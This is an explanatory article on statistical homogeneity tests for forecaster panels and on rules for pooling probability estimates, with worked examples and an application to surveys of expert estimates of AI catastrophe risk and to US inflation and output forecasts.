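# Homogeneity tests for forecasters and the pooling of expert probability estimates of AI risk

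## What it means to pool forecasters

A homogeneity test is a statistical test of whether the members of a group behave enough alike for one description to fit them all. Economists run such tests on forecasters, the bank economists, company analysts and academics who regularly answer surveys with their predictions of inflation or output. If the forecasters look alike, an analyst can pool their records and study them as one, but otherwise the pooled result may not describe any of them. The same problem arises in newer surveys that ask specialists for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, when their answers are combined into a single figure.

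Pooling starts with a forecaster panel, a table with a row for each of N forecasters and a column for each of T questions or dates. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used a typical one, drawn from a questionnaire that the American Statistical Association mailed every quarter to professional analysts of business conditions. The 42 surveys he took, from late 1968 to early 1979, include 172 people. Many replied only once or a few times, so he kept the 79 who had answered at least 12 surveys, though even their rows have gaps. He studied their predictions of six quantities, including inflation, real output growth and unemployment, for the current quarter and each of the next four.

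### One word, two operations

"Pooling" is an unlucky term, because people use it for two quite different operations on such a table.

Estimation pooling means fitting one set of parameters to all the forecasters' data together. An analyst who wants to know whether professionals underestimate inflation could combine the 79 records and estimate a single bias that describes forecasters as a group. Zarnowitz instead fitted each forecaster separately, and also fitted the group average.

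Opinion pooling means combining several forecasters' probabilities for one event into a single probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. The meteorologist trusts three weather models equally, and their estimates are 10%, 25% and 70%. Pooling them gives the governor one estimate of the chance that the hurricane will hit Miami.

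Econometricians developed homogeneity tests for estimation pooling. Applying them to opinion pooling needs a justification, because averaging forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70% doesn't involve estimating a bias or any other parameter. The spread in those forecasts doesn't show that the forecasters differ in their habits, since two forecasters with the same habits will give different answers if they have seen different evidence.

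### The regression behind the tests

The habits in question are the two parameters of a regression that Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out. Take one forecaster's past predictions P and the actual outcomes A, and fit a straight line through the points:

$$A_t = \alpha + \beta P_t + v_t$$

Perfect forecasts would all lie on the line with α = 0 and β = 1. The intercept α measures bias. Someone who guesses too low by the same amount every year has a positive intercept, and would do better by adding that amount to every forecast. The slope β measures responsiveness. It is above 1 for someone who guesses too low when the outcome is high and too high when it is low, and below 1 for someone whose predictions swing too widely.

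The intercept and slope have to be read together, as an example from Mincer and Zarnowitz shows. Ten annual forecasts of spending on plant and equipment, for 1953 to 1962, averaged $32.0 billion, against an actual average of $32.6 billion, so there was hardly any overall bias. Yet the fitted intercept is 13.3 and the slope 0.605. The forecasts varied too much, so the fitted line adjusts a forecast of $40 billion down to $37.5 billion and a forecast of $25 billion up to $28.4 billion. Mincer and Zarnowitz attribute 44% of the mean squared error to the slope and only 4% to the difference between the averages.

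With a panel, each forecaster i has their own regression line, with parameters α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub>. Homogeneity is the hypothesis that α<sub>i</sub> = α and β<sub>i</sub> = β for every forecaster. Economics papers call this micro-homogeneity, and Pesaran and Weale (2005), in *Survey Expectations*, warn against imposing it without a test. Their regression has the forecast error on the left-hand side, so an ideal forecaster has α<sub>i</sub> = 0 and β<sub>i</sub> = 0 instead of 0 and 1, but homogeneity means the same thing in both versions.

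Forecasters can be homogeneous and still all be biased, for example if everyone in the panel has an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.5. But if their parameters differ, they can't all have the ideal ones.

Running the regression on the group's average forecast can hide individual bias or wrongly suggest that forecasters are irrational. If one forecaster is always a point too high and another always a point too low, their average is unbiased. Pesaran and Weale, following earlier work by Figlewski and Wachtel, show that the average can also fail the regression even when every individual makes proper use of their information. Suppose each of N forecasters holds one private piece of the information that determines the outcome. Even if each uses that piece properly, the average forecast carries only one Nth of what the group knows, and its errors correlate with the forecast itself. Estimation pooling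 keeps the individual records, but Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, argue that it solves the problem only if micro-homogeneity holds.

### Null hypothesis, size and power

A homogeneity test starts from the null hypothesis that all forecasters share the same parameters, and keeps it unless the data contradict it strongly enough. Swamy's test, the classic one, rejects the null when the parameter estimates for individual forecasters vary around the pooled estimate more than chance would explain.

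Such a test can err by rejecting a true null or by failing to reject a false one. Its size is the probability that it rejects a true null, which researchers conventionally set at 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false null, which researchers can't set directly because it depends on how far the null is from the truth and how much data there is. For example, suppose we toss a coin 20 times and call it unfair if it lands heads at most 5 times or at least 15 times. This test has a size of about 4%. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, the test detects that it is unfair in about 13% of attempts. With 200 tosses and a comparable size, it does so nearly 80% of the time.

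Failure to reject homogeneity can mean that the forecasters are alike, or that the panel is too short to tell. With only 12 forecasts from a person, the estimates of their intercept and slope are imprecise, and estimates that imprecise will overlap even for forecasters with quite different habits. Zarnowitz paid a good deal of attention to sample size for this reason.

The nominal 5% size can also be wrong. The simplest tests assume that forecasters' errors are independent of one another, but a common shock such as an oil crisis pushes the errors of everyone predicting the same inflation figure in the same direction. Their estimates then resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their forecasting habits, and the test's true size can be far from 5%.

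### Three rules for opinion pooling

Most methods for pooling opinions use log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Going from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.01%. Neyman calls log-odds the units of Bayesian evidence, because a person who updates correctly on new evidence adds its strength to their earlier log-odds.

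Take five invented forecasters of one event:

| Forecaster | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| C | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| D | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| E | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities, here 12.5%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. The geometric mean of odds comes from averaging the log-odds, which gives −3.66, and converting back: odds of about 1 to 39, or 2.5%. (Neyman and others call this the logarithmic pool.) The gap between the largest and the smallest of these figures is a factor of six, on identical data. The rules also react to different people:

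| | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five as above | 12.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| A moves from 0.1% to 0.001% | 12.5% | 2% | 1.0% |
| E moves from 50% to 90% | 20.5% | 2% | 3.8% |

E alone contributes 10 of the 12.5 percentage points in the linear pool, while any small estimate from A would barely change it. A has real influence on the geometric mean of odds, and an estimate of 0% from A would make the result zero unless another forecaster answered 100%. The median doesn't depend on how low A's estimate is or how high E's is.

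The right pooling rule depends on why the forecasts differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the correct probability. Averaging is exact when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Their example is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge", where the claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%. If these two probabilities instead came from independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%, multiplying the odds would be exact and give 63%. The geometric mean of odds, which gives 57% here, is exact in narrower circumstances, such as when two independent sources both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence warrants.

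Neyman illustrates how much the overlap in evidence matters with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one toss come up heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4 if they saw different ones. No average of two forecasts of 2/3 can equal 3/4, which is the reason for extremizing, or pushing the pooled forecast further from the prior.

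In practice, nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual intuition that linear pooling suits redundant information and logarithmic pooling suits independent sources. It also cites an earlier theoretical result that, in the worst case, combining everybody's forecasts beats picking one forecaster at random by no more than a constant factor. But empirical results are more encouraging. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted a log-odds formula to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Neyman cites their work as evidence that the logarithmic pool usually beats the linear one and that extremizing helps further.

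The choice of pooling method is still disputed. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts, one at 1% and one at 10%, and a reader with no idea which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the reader is uncertain about which expert is right, the situation is the same as in the Cambridge case, and 5.5% is correct.

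### Does combining require homogeneity?

Homogeneity may be a precondition for only some uses of forecasters' combined estimates, and even for pooled estimation the requirement is less strict than the tests suggest. *Forecasting With Panel Data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2022) compares predicting a unit's next outcome with parameters estimated from that unit alone and with parameters pooled over all units. Separate estimates are noisy, but the noise shrinks as the number of time periods, T, grows. Pooled estimates are less noisy, but they are biased for each unit by an amount that depends on how much the units differ, and more data does not remove that bias.

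In the simplest case the only parameter is a unit's average level, such as a forecaster's average error. Let σ² be the variance of the ordinary noise, ω² the variance of the true levels across units, and T the number of observations per unit. Separate estimation then adds about σ²/T to the expected squared error, and pooling adds about ω². With T = 12, pooling is more accurate when ω is below roughly 0.29σ, even though homogeneity is false for any ω above zero. Their test therefore compares expected accuracy rather than testing whether the differences are statistically significant. In their applications, pooled estimates were more accurate than separate ones for house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas and for the returns of some 23,000 stocks, but less accurate for 202 categories of consumer prices. Applying this to forecasters requires caution because the theory assumes independent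 errors across units. A common shock would reduce the advantage of pooling, since averaging over people can't cancel an error they share.

Opinion pooling is linked even more loosely to homogeneity. The Cambridge average is right for sources that disagree because they describe different situations, and requiring them to agree first would be strange. But reporting a survey average with a narrow margin of error because there were several hundred respondents treats their answers as noisy readings of one underlying value. That use depends on something like homogeneity, and on independence.

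This is especially hard to sort out for AI catastrophe. The regression needs outcomes, but no such catastrophe has happened, and a forecast for 2100 will not resolve in time to correct anyone. Experts also answer few questions each, sometimes only one, and two parameters cannot be estimated from one answer. In surveys such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, answers to the same question can differ by orders of magnitude, and the three pooling rules disagree most when answers are that far apart.

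Some methods don't require outcomes. Neyman describes Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which rewards forecasters partly for giving answers that are more common than the group expected. Frongillo and colleagues show that one extra question, in which an expert predicts a colleague's answer, can separate what the experts all know from what each knows privately. Neither method shows whether the whole group's estimates are too high or too low. To judge that, an analyst has to use forecasters' track records on questions that do resolve, such as next year's inflation or an AI system's score on a benchmark, and assume that their habits there carry over to a question about human extinction.

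## Random-coefficient tests worked through on a small panel

A panel of 79 forecasters, each with a bias and a responsiveness, has 158 parameters. An analyst could estimate all 158 separately, or assume that everyone has the same pair and estimate just two. The random-coefficient model instead treats each forecaster's pair as a draw from a common distribution, so the analyst only has to estimate the distribution's centre and spread. Hsiao and Pesaran (2004), in *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*, describe this as a middle ground between assuming that everyone is the same, which is implausible, and treating everyone as different, which is infeasible.

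### The model and Swamy's statistic

Let y<sub>it</sub> be the quantity to explain for forecaster i on question t, and let x<sub>it</sub> be a list of K regressors. In the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, y is the outcome and x contains the number 1 and the forecast, so K = 2. The model is

$$y_{it} = x_{it}'\beta_i + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad \beta_i = \beta + \eta_i$$

The equation on the left is forecaster i's regression, with errors of variance σ<sub>i</sub>². On the right, β contains the average parameters and η<sub>i</sub> is forecaster i's departure from them, which has mean zero and variance Δ. If K = 2, Δ is a 2 × 2 matrix containing the variances of the intercepts and slopes and their covariance. Homogeneity means that Δ = 0.

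The econometrician P. A. V. B. Swamy published his test in 1970. The analyst first runs a separate regression for each forecaster, which gives an estimate of β<sub>i</sub> and of the error variance σ<sub>i</sub>². The next step is to average the individual estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, to get a pooled estimate. The dispersion statistic then adds up the squared gaps between the individual estimates and the pooled one:

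$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat\beta_i - \hat\beta)' \, \frac{X_i'X_i}{\hat\sigma_i^2} \, (\hat\beta_i - \hat\beta)$$

X<sub>i</sub> is the matrix of forecaster i's regressors. The fraction in the middle is the precision (inverse variance) of forecaster i's estimate, so a gap counts for more if it comes from a long record with small errors.

If homogeneity holds and each forecaster has answered many questions, S has a chi-squared distribution with K(N−1) degrees of freedom. Each of the N forecasters contributes K squared gaps, and fitting the pooled estimate to the same data removes K degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so for 79 forecasters with an intercept and a slope each, S averages 156 under homogeneity. A 5% test rejects homogeneity when S is above about 186.

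### Five forecasters

The arithmetic is easiest with one parameter. Suppose five forecasters give probabilities on the same T questions, and each question has a benchmark probability, such as a prediction market price. Let y<sub>it</sub> be forecaster i's log-odds on question t minus the benchmark's log-odds. The only regressor is the constant 1, so K = 1 and β<sub>i</sub> is the forecaster's average gap from the benchmark. Suppose we also know that the gaps on single questions have a standard deviation of 1 around that average.

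The five averages are −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. With a benchmark of 10%, a gap of 0.6 means a forecast of about 17%, and a gap of −0.5 means one of about 6%. The averages have a mean of 0, so the pooled estimate is 0. An average over T questions has variance 1/T, so each forecaster adds T times their squared gap to the statistic.

| Forecaster | Average gap | Squared gap | Contribution, 8 questions | Contribution, 20 questions |
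|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 5.0 |
| W | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 7.2 |
| Sum | | 0.74 | 5.92 | 14.8 |

With four degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 9.49. After 8 questions the statistic is 5.92, and homogeneous forecasters would produce a value at least that large about 21% of the time, so the test doesn't reject. After 20 questions it is 14.8, which homogeneous forecasters would exceed about 0.5% of the time, so the test rejects. The five averages are the same in both cases, and with those averages the statistic first exceeds the critical value at the 13th question.

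So an analyst who had stopped at 8 questions could have reported that the forecasters showed no significant differences, which is true, and then treated them as interchangeable, which doesn't follow. To see how weak the evidence is, suppose that forecasters' true average gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3, so that Δ = 0.09. Each observed average then has variance Δ + 1/T, and S behaves like a chi-squared variable multiplied by 1 + TΔ. This gives the power of the test exactly:

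| | 8 questions | 20 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 forecasters | 24% | 50% | 79% |
| 50 forecasters | 86% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

With five forecasters and eight questions, the test misses real differences three times out of four. Adding questions helps, and so does adding forecasters, at least when the differences are spread across the whole panel. A single outlying forecaster among many is much harder to detect.

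### Estimating how much forecasters differ

The same numbers give an estimate of Δ itself. The five averages have a sample variance of 0.74/4 = 0.185. Part of that is noise, since an average over T questions would vary by 1/T even if everybody were the same. The estimator that Hsiao and Pesaran attribute to Swamy subtracts the noise:

$$\hat\Delta = 0.185 - \frac{1}{T}$$

The variance estimate is 0.06 with 8 questions and 0.135 with 20. With 5 questions it is −0.015, an impossible value for a variance, because the averages vary slightly less than we would expect from noise alone. For such cases, Hsiao and Pesaran report Swamy's suggestion to skip the subtraction and use 0.185. That is too high on average, but it can't be negative, and the bias disappears as T grows.

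A confidence interval is more informative than the estimate. After 8 questions, the 95% interval for Δ runs from 0 to about 1.4, so the data are consistent with identical forecasters and also with forecasters whose habits vary more than their answers do from question to question. After 20 questions, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.5. The lower end is now above zero, but the upper end has hardly changed because five people are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

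Readers who know medical meta-analysis will recognise all of this. A meta-analyst combines estimates of a treatment's effect from several clinical trials and first checks whether the trials agree. Cochran's Q, the usual statistic, is the sum of squared gaps between the trials' estimates and their weighted average, with weights equal to the precisions. With one parameter per forecaster, Swamy's statistic is the same thing, with forecasters in place of trials. Meta-analysts often also report I², the share of the variation between estimates that exceeds what noise would produce:

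$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (N-1)}{Q}$$

I² is set to zero if it comes out negative. In this panel, I² is 32% with 8 questions and 73% with 20. It also equals the estimated Δ divided by 0.185, the total variance of the averages.

I², the share of the variance due to real differences between forecasters, rises with the number of questions even when those differences stay the same. If the true Δ is 0.09, I² is 42% with 8 questions, 64% with 20 and 82% with 50. I² is therefore a poor way to compare the diversity of a panel with short records and one with long records. The estimate of Δ, with its interval, is better for that.

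In the random-coefficient model, the best guess of a forecaster's true parameter is a weighted average of their own estimate and the group's. The weight on their own estimate is Δ/(Δ + 1/T), which equals I² when Δ is replaced by its estimate. For forecaster Z, whose observed average is 0.6, the best guess is 0.19 after 8 questions and 0.44 after 20.

Δ also affects the group estimate when records have different lengths. Under homogeneity, someone with 50 answers gets about six times the weight of someone with 8. If Δ = 0.09, they get only about twice the weight, because even a long record describes just one person.

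### Rejections that don't matter

The test can also mislead in the other direction, because with enough data it will reject homogeneity over differences too small to matter for pooling. *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* (Kutta and Dette, 2022) shows this in a simulation of 50 units, each with 20 observations and two slopes. The simulation places the true slopes evenly around a circle and varies its radius. When the squared radius is 0.02, Swamy's test rejects homogeneity about half the time, although the pooled estimate has only about a fifth of the mean squared error of the individual ones. At 0.06 the test rejects almost always, and pooling still has the smaller error. The two methods become equally accurate only at about 0.09.

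By Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann's comparison, when each forecaster answers 8 questions, pooling is more accurate if Δ is below roughly 1/8, or 0.125. If Δ is 0.06, the test rejects homogeneity 17% of the time with five forecasters and 64% of the time with 50, although the case for pooling is about equally good in both panels.

Kutta and Dette propose testing for approximate homogeneity instead. The analyst chooses a tolerance, and the test rejects only if the average squared distance between the individual parameters and their mean is significantly above it. This seems a better match for most purposes, though someone has to defend the tolerance. If the goal is accurate estimates, the comparison with 1/T gives a natural tolerance. It's harder to choose one for a claim like "these experts all think alike".

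### Two hundred forecasters

In the example we knew that the error standard deviation was 1. In practice the analyst has to estimate it from each forecaster's residuals, which makes Swamy's test unreliable when there are many forecasters. His chi-squared result assumes that the number of questions T grows while the number of forecasters N stays fixed, but surveys usually have many forecasters and few questions.

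Pesaran and Yamagata simulated Swamy's test in *Testing Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* (2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2008). With 200 units and 20 observations each, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 34% of the time instead of 5%. The rejection rate fell to about 5% only when each unit had 200 observations.

The cause is dividing by the estimated variance. Some forecasters have unusually small residuals by luck, and underestimating the variance inflates a forecaster's contribution by more than overestimating it deflates one. With 20 observations per forecaster and a regression with an intercept and one slope, a contribution that should average 1 averages 18/16, or 1.125. With five forecasters, this raises the expected statistic from 4 to 4.5, well short of the critical value of 9.49. With 200 forecasters, it rises from 199 to about 224, and the critical value is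 233. A rough normal approximation then gives a rejection rate of 36%, close to the simulated figure.

Pesaran and Yamagata make two changes. They estimate each unit's error variance from the residuals around the pooled slopes, so that a large gap between a forecaster and the group also enlarges the variance by which the formula divides it. With normal errors, and regressors that don't depend on past errors, each contribution then averages exactly K under the null hypothesis, however few observations there are. They also replace the chi-squared table with a standardised statistic

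$$\tilde\Delta = \sqrt{N}\;\frac{\tilde S/N - K}{v(T,K)}, \qquad v^2(T,K) = \frac{2K(T-K-1)}{T+1}$$

where S̃ is the statistic with the new variances and K counts only the slopes. (Their Δ̃ is a test statistic and has nothing to do with the variance Δ.) Under homogeneity it approaches a standard normal distribution as N and T both grow, so a value above 1.645 is a rejection at the 5% level. Their simulated size with 200 units and only 10 observations each was 4.5%, even with skewed errors.

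Pesaran and Yamagata then tried the test on the earnings of 1,031 American men, with about 18 years of data each on average. They tested the persistence of earnings, meaning how much of an unusually good or bad year carries over to the next. The test strongly rejected homogeneity, both in the full sample and separately among high school dropouts, high school graduates and college graduates. The pooled estimates for these groups ranged from 0.52 for the dropouts to 0.72 for the college graduates. They note that a rejection shows that heterogeneity is statistically important but gives no guidance on how to deal with it. The total also doesn't identify the people who differ, although the individual contributions, like forecaster Z's 7.2, offer a hint.

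### Testing from the pooled residuals

The statistics so far require fitting the model separately for each forecaster. Su and Chen (2013), in *Testing Homogeneity in Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, fit only the pooled model. If all forecasters share the same parameters, the regressors should not explain the pooled model's residuals. To test this, they regress each forecaster's residuals on that forecaster's own regressors. The statistic adds up the variation that these regressions explain, subtracts the amount expected by chance and divides by an estimated standard deviation. It is approximately standard normal under homogeneity.

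For the five forecasters, the pooled residuals are the gaps, and the only regressor is the constant. The explained variation is T times the sum of the forecasters' squared average gaps, which is again 5.92 or 14.8. In this case, the residual-based test differs from Swamy's only in how it corrects for chance.

Su and Chen's test is preferable because it can handle common shocks. In their model, unobserved shocks affect every unit, but to different degrees. Their method for estimating these shocks only works if the slopes are homogeneous, so the pooled model is the natural starting point. The units still have to be independent after accounting for the shocks, and N and T both have to be large. The second requirement is a serious one for surveys. Raiola and Salish (2026), in *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity*, simulated panels of 100 units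 and found that with 10 observations each the test rejects far too often, especially with four regressors. To improve the test's behaviour in finite samples, Su and Chen recommend a bootstrap, which simulates the distribution of the statistic by resampling the residuals.

The test in *Lagrange multiplier type tests for slope homogeneity in panel data models* (Breitung, Roling and Salish, 2016) uses the random-coefficient model and checks directly whether the variance of the coefficients across forecasters is zero. With 79 forecasters and two parameters, Swamy's test checks 156 equalities, whereas this test checks only whether two variances are zero.

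It uses pairs of residuals from the same forecaster. Suppose a forecaster's true average gap is 0.6 above the group's. On any two questions, both residuals will tend to be positive, and their product will average 0.36. For someone 0.6 below the group, both will tend to be negative and the product again averages 0.36. If nobody has a persistent gap, positive and negative products cancel out. Averaged over all forecasters, then, the products estimate Δ. The general formula for the k-th regressor adds up the products over every pair of questions s and t:

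$$\hat s_k = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{s<t} \left(x_{is,k}\,\hat\varepsilon_{is}\right)\left(x_{it,k}\,\hat\varepsilon_{it}\right)$$

The test squares these sums and scales them by their estimated variance, which gives a chi-squared statistic with K degrees of freedom. Because no step requires a precise estimate for any single forecaster, T can stay small as long as N is large. Of the three later tests, this is the only one with a valid large-sample distribution when T is fixed. Juhl and Lugovskyy (2014) offer a related test with the same property in *A Test for Slope Heterogeneity in Fixed Effects Models*.

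Breitung and colleagues report that their test can be substantially more powerful than Pesaran and Yamagata's when there are few time periods. The advantage was smaller in Raiola and Salish's simulations, where only a minority of the units differed from the rest. All three later tests usually had similar power, though the variance test was somewhat more powerful with 10 observations and four regressors.

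A test can be valid with few questions and still have little power. If each respondent answers two questions, each contributes only one pair. With the same noise as before and Δ = 0.09, the average product is 0.09 and the standard deviation of a single product is about 1.1. Detecting this difference from zero with 80% probability takes roughly a thousand respondents. With 8 questions, each respondent contributes 28 pairs, and a few dozen respondents are enough.

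### Errors that forecasters share

The basic versions of these tests assume that a forecaster's errors on different questions are unrelated, and that different forecasters' errors are unrelated. All but the simplest tests allow error variance to differ between forecasters. The random-coefficient model also assumes that a forecaster's parameters are unrelated to the regressors, which would fail if, for instance, the most biased forecasters chose to answer different kinds of questions than the others did.

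The standard tests assume independence across forecasters, which Kutta and Dette call an important weakness, and common shocks violate that assumption. Suppose that, in the five-forecaster example, half of the error variance on each question comes from a surprise that affects all five equally, such as a benchmark price that was wrong that day. Since they answer the same questions, the surprise moves all five averages by the same amount and doesn't change the gaps between them. The error variance in the gaps is then only half the value used in the statistic. The test's true size falls from 5% to less than 0.1%, and its power with 8 questions and Δ = 0.09 falls from 24% to 10%.

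The distortion can also go the other way. The shared surprise might push three of the forecasters up and the other two down, perhaps because the two groups rely on opposite theories. If it still accounts for half the variance, the test rejects true homogeneity about 10% of the time. If some forecasters answered only during a crisis and others only in calm years, the effect of the crisis will also look like a difference in their habits. Adding forecasters doesn't fix these problems, because the new ones are exposed to the same surprises. Some later tests, such as the Swamy-type test in Ando and Bai's *A simple new test for slope homogeneity in panel data models* (2015), explicitly allow for common shocks.

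### One question per forecaster

In some surveys of AI risk, each respondent gives a single probability for a single event. None of the four tests works on such data. In Swamy's test, a regression through one data point fits perfectly, which leaves no residuals to estimate the error variance from. Pesaran and Yamagata's variance estimate divides by T − 1, which is zero. In Su and Chen's test, the constant explains each residual completely, and after the correction for chance the statistic is zero divided by zero. The variance test has no pairs to multiply.

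The variance of the answers to one question is Δ + σ², where σ² is the variance of an individual's noise, and no formula can separate the two without outside information. The invented forecasters A to E, whose probabilities for one event ran from 0.1% to 50%, have log-odds with a variance of 7.2. If σ = 1, the dispersion statistic is 28.8 and the test strongly rejects homogeneity. If σ = 2, the statistic is 7.2 and the test doesn't reject. The result changes at a σ of about 1.74, where one person's answers to equivalent questions would typically differ from their own average by a factor of nearly six in odds. For a question about human extinction, where few people have a settled number in mind, it's hard to say whether σ is above or below that value.

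Measuring σ by asking the same people twice could underestimate the noise, because respondents may remember their first answer and repeat it. Asking about related events is also less useful than it seems. For example, someone's probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 depend on the same beliefs about the speed of AI progress. If those beliefs are wrong, both answers will be wrong in the same direction, and a test based on pairs of residuals will count the shared mistake as a lasting trait of the forecaster.

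## Inflation and output forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters

Economists started to argue about pooling forecasters when they used surveys to test the rational expectations hypothesis, which holds that people make full use of the information they have. If it is true, nothing forecasters knew at the time should predict their errors. In the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, a rational forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Economists disagreed about whether to fit this regression to the average forecast, to each forecaster separately, or to all forecasters together, with a single intercept and slope.

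Most of the evidence comes from the quarterly survey that Zarnowitz used, which began in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and it is now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### One regression, three slopes

In *The Formation of Inflationary Expectations*, Figlewski and Wachtel (1981) used an older survey of economic forecasters, which the financial columnist Joseph Livingston had conducted twice a year since 1947. They pooled 1,864 individual inflation forecasts into one regression, then reran it with less weight on periods when errors were much larger. They concluded that the forecasts were biased. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) note in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* that this evidence of bias was stronger than in tests on the survey averages.

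Zarnowitz instead tested his 79 forecasters one at a time. At the 5% level, about half of the individual inflation series failed the joint test of a zero intercept and a unit slope, compared with 6% to 12% for the other five variables. Nearly all of them underestimated inflation in the 1970s. At a horizon of three quarters, 99% of the forecasters guessed too low on average, by a mean of 0.49 percentage points a quarter, and the standard deviation of that bias across forecasters was only 0.17.

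The results depended heavily on the length of a forecaster's record. Among people who had answered 12 to 19 surveys, 17% of the inflation series failed the test, compared with 76% among those who had answered 20 or more. Both groups had spread their answers about equally over the decade, so Zarnowitz attributed the gap to the test's low power on short records.

He also ran pooled regressions, to show why he distrusted them. His results for three variables give three different slopes for the same forecasts:

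| Forecast | Mean of the individual slopes | Slope for the group average (F-statistic) | Pooled slope (F-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal output growth, current quarter | 0.87 | 1.26 (2.2) | 0.77 (67) |
| Nominal output growth, three quarters ahead | 0.46 | 0.95 (0.4) | 0.35 (181) |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.81 | 1.17 (4.4) | 0.67 (228) |
| Inflation, three quarters ahead | 0.36 | 0.56 (10.2) | 0.25 (787) |
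| Unemployment, current quarter | 1.00 | 1.00 (2.9) | 0.99 (34) |
| Unemployment, three quarters ahead | 0.88 | 0.81 (3.1) | 0.80 (128) |

The F-statistic tests whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, and values above roughly 3 are significant at the 5% level. The test does not come close to rejecting this hypothesis for the average forecast of output growth three quarters ahead, but it rejects it by a wide margin in the pooled regression on the same survey.

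Part of this pattern is pure arithmetic. If everyone answers every survey, then

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = b_{\text{average}} \times \frac{V}{V + D}$$

where V is the variance of the group average over time and D is the average squared distance between individual forecasts and the group average of the same quarter, in other words the disagreement. The fraction can't exceed 1, so the pooled slope is always closer to zero than the slope for the group average. Zarnowitz's slopes imply a fraction of about 37% for output growth three quarters ahead, 45% for inflation three quarters ahead and 99% for unemployment. (These are approximate because his panel has gaps.) Figlewski and Wachtel were therefore bound to find a lower slope in the pooled data. The open question was whether the lower slope or the higher one describes the forecasters correctly.

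### Keane and Runkle pool with correlated errors

The F-statistics are huge for a separate reason. An ordinary pooled regression treats every forecast as independent, although forecasters of the same quarter all face the same surprise. Zarnowitz's surveys had 43 respondents on average, so 42 surveys give about 1,800 forecasts. If the errors of any two forecasters in the same quarter had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error would be 1 + 42 × 0.5 = 22 times what the regression assumes, and the 1,800 forecasts would contain about as much information on bias as 82 independent ones. As a rough correction, dividing the F-statistics by 22 would lower the one for current-quarter unemployment from 34 to about 1.5, which is not significant, but the one for inflation three quarters ahead would still be about 36.

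Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, built a correction of this kind into their test. They pooled individual price forecasts from professional forecasters and estimated the uncertainty in a way that stays valid when errors are correlated across people. Unlike most earlier studies, they did not reject rationality. They gave several reasons for this besides the new estimator, including that individual forecasts avoid the bias that comes from averaging and that professionals have an economic incentive to state what they really expect.

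Keane and Runkle also changed the outcome, comparing forecasts with the first published figures for prices and output rather than the late revised data that Zarnowitz used. Statistical agencies revise these figures, sometimes for years, and Zarnowitz acknowledged that using revised data makes forecasters responsible for predicting the revisions too. Keane and Runkle's finding does not show that Zarnowitz miscalculated, because a forecaster can be unbiased about the first published figure and biased about the revised one.

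Keane and Runkle's criterion for rationality is stricter than a zero intercept and a unit slope. In *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, an article for undergraduates, they call a forecast rational if nothing the forecaster knew when making it could have predicted the error. Pooling forecasters greatly increases the amount of data for testing this, but a pooled regression assumes that every forecaster has the same parameters, and their correction for correlated errors does not make that assumption true.

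### Why the average and the pool can both go wrong

Bonham and Cohen objected in a comment, *Testing the rationality of price forecasts* (1995), and Keane and Runkle replied the same year. The economist Lloyd Thomas later found no significant bias in two surveys of inflation expectations between 1960 and 1997. Bonham and Cohen responded in *Testing the Rational Expectations Hypothesis using Survey Data* (2000) with a similar objection to consensus regressions, which use the average forecast. They argued that two problems, which they called private information bias and micro-heterogeneity bias, affect such tests. Their 2001 paper, *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, gives the full argument.

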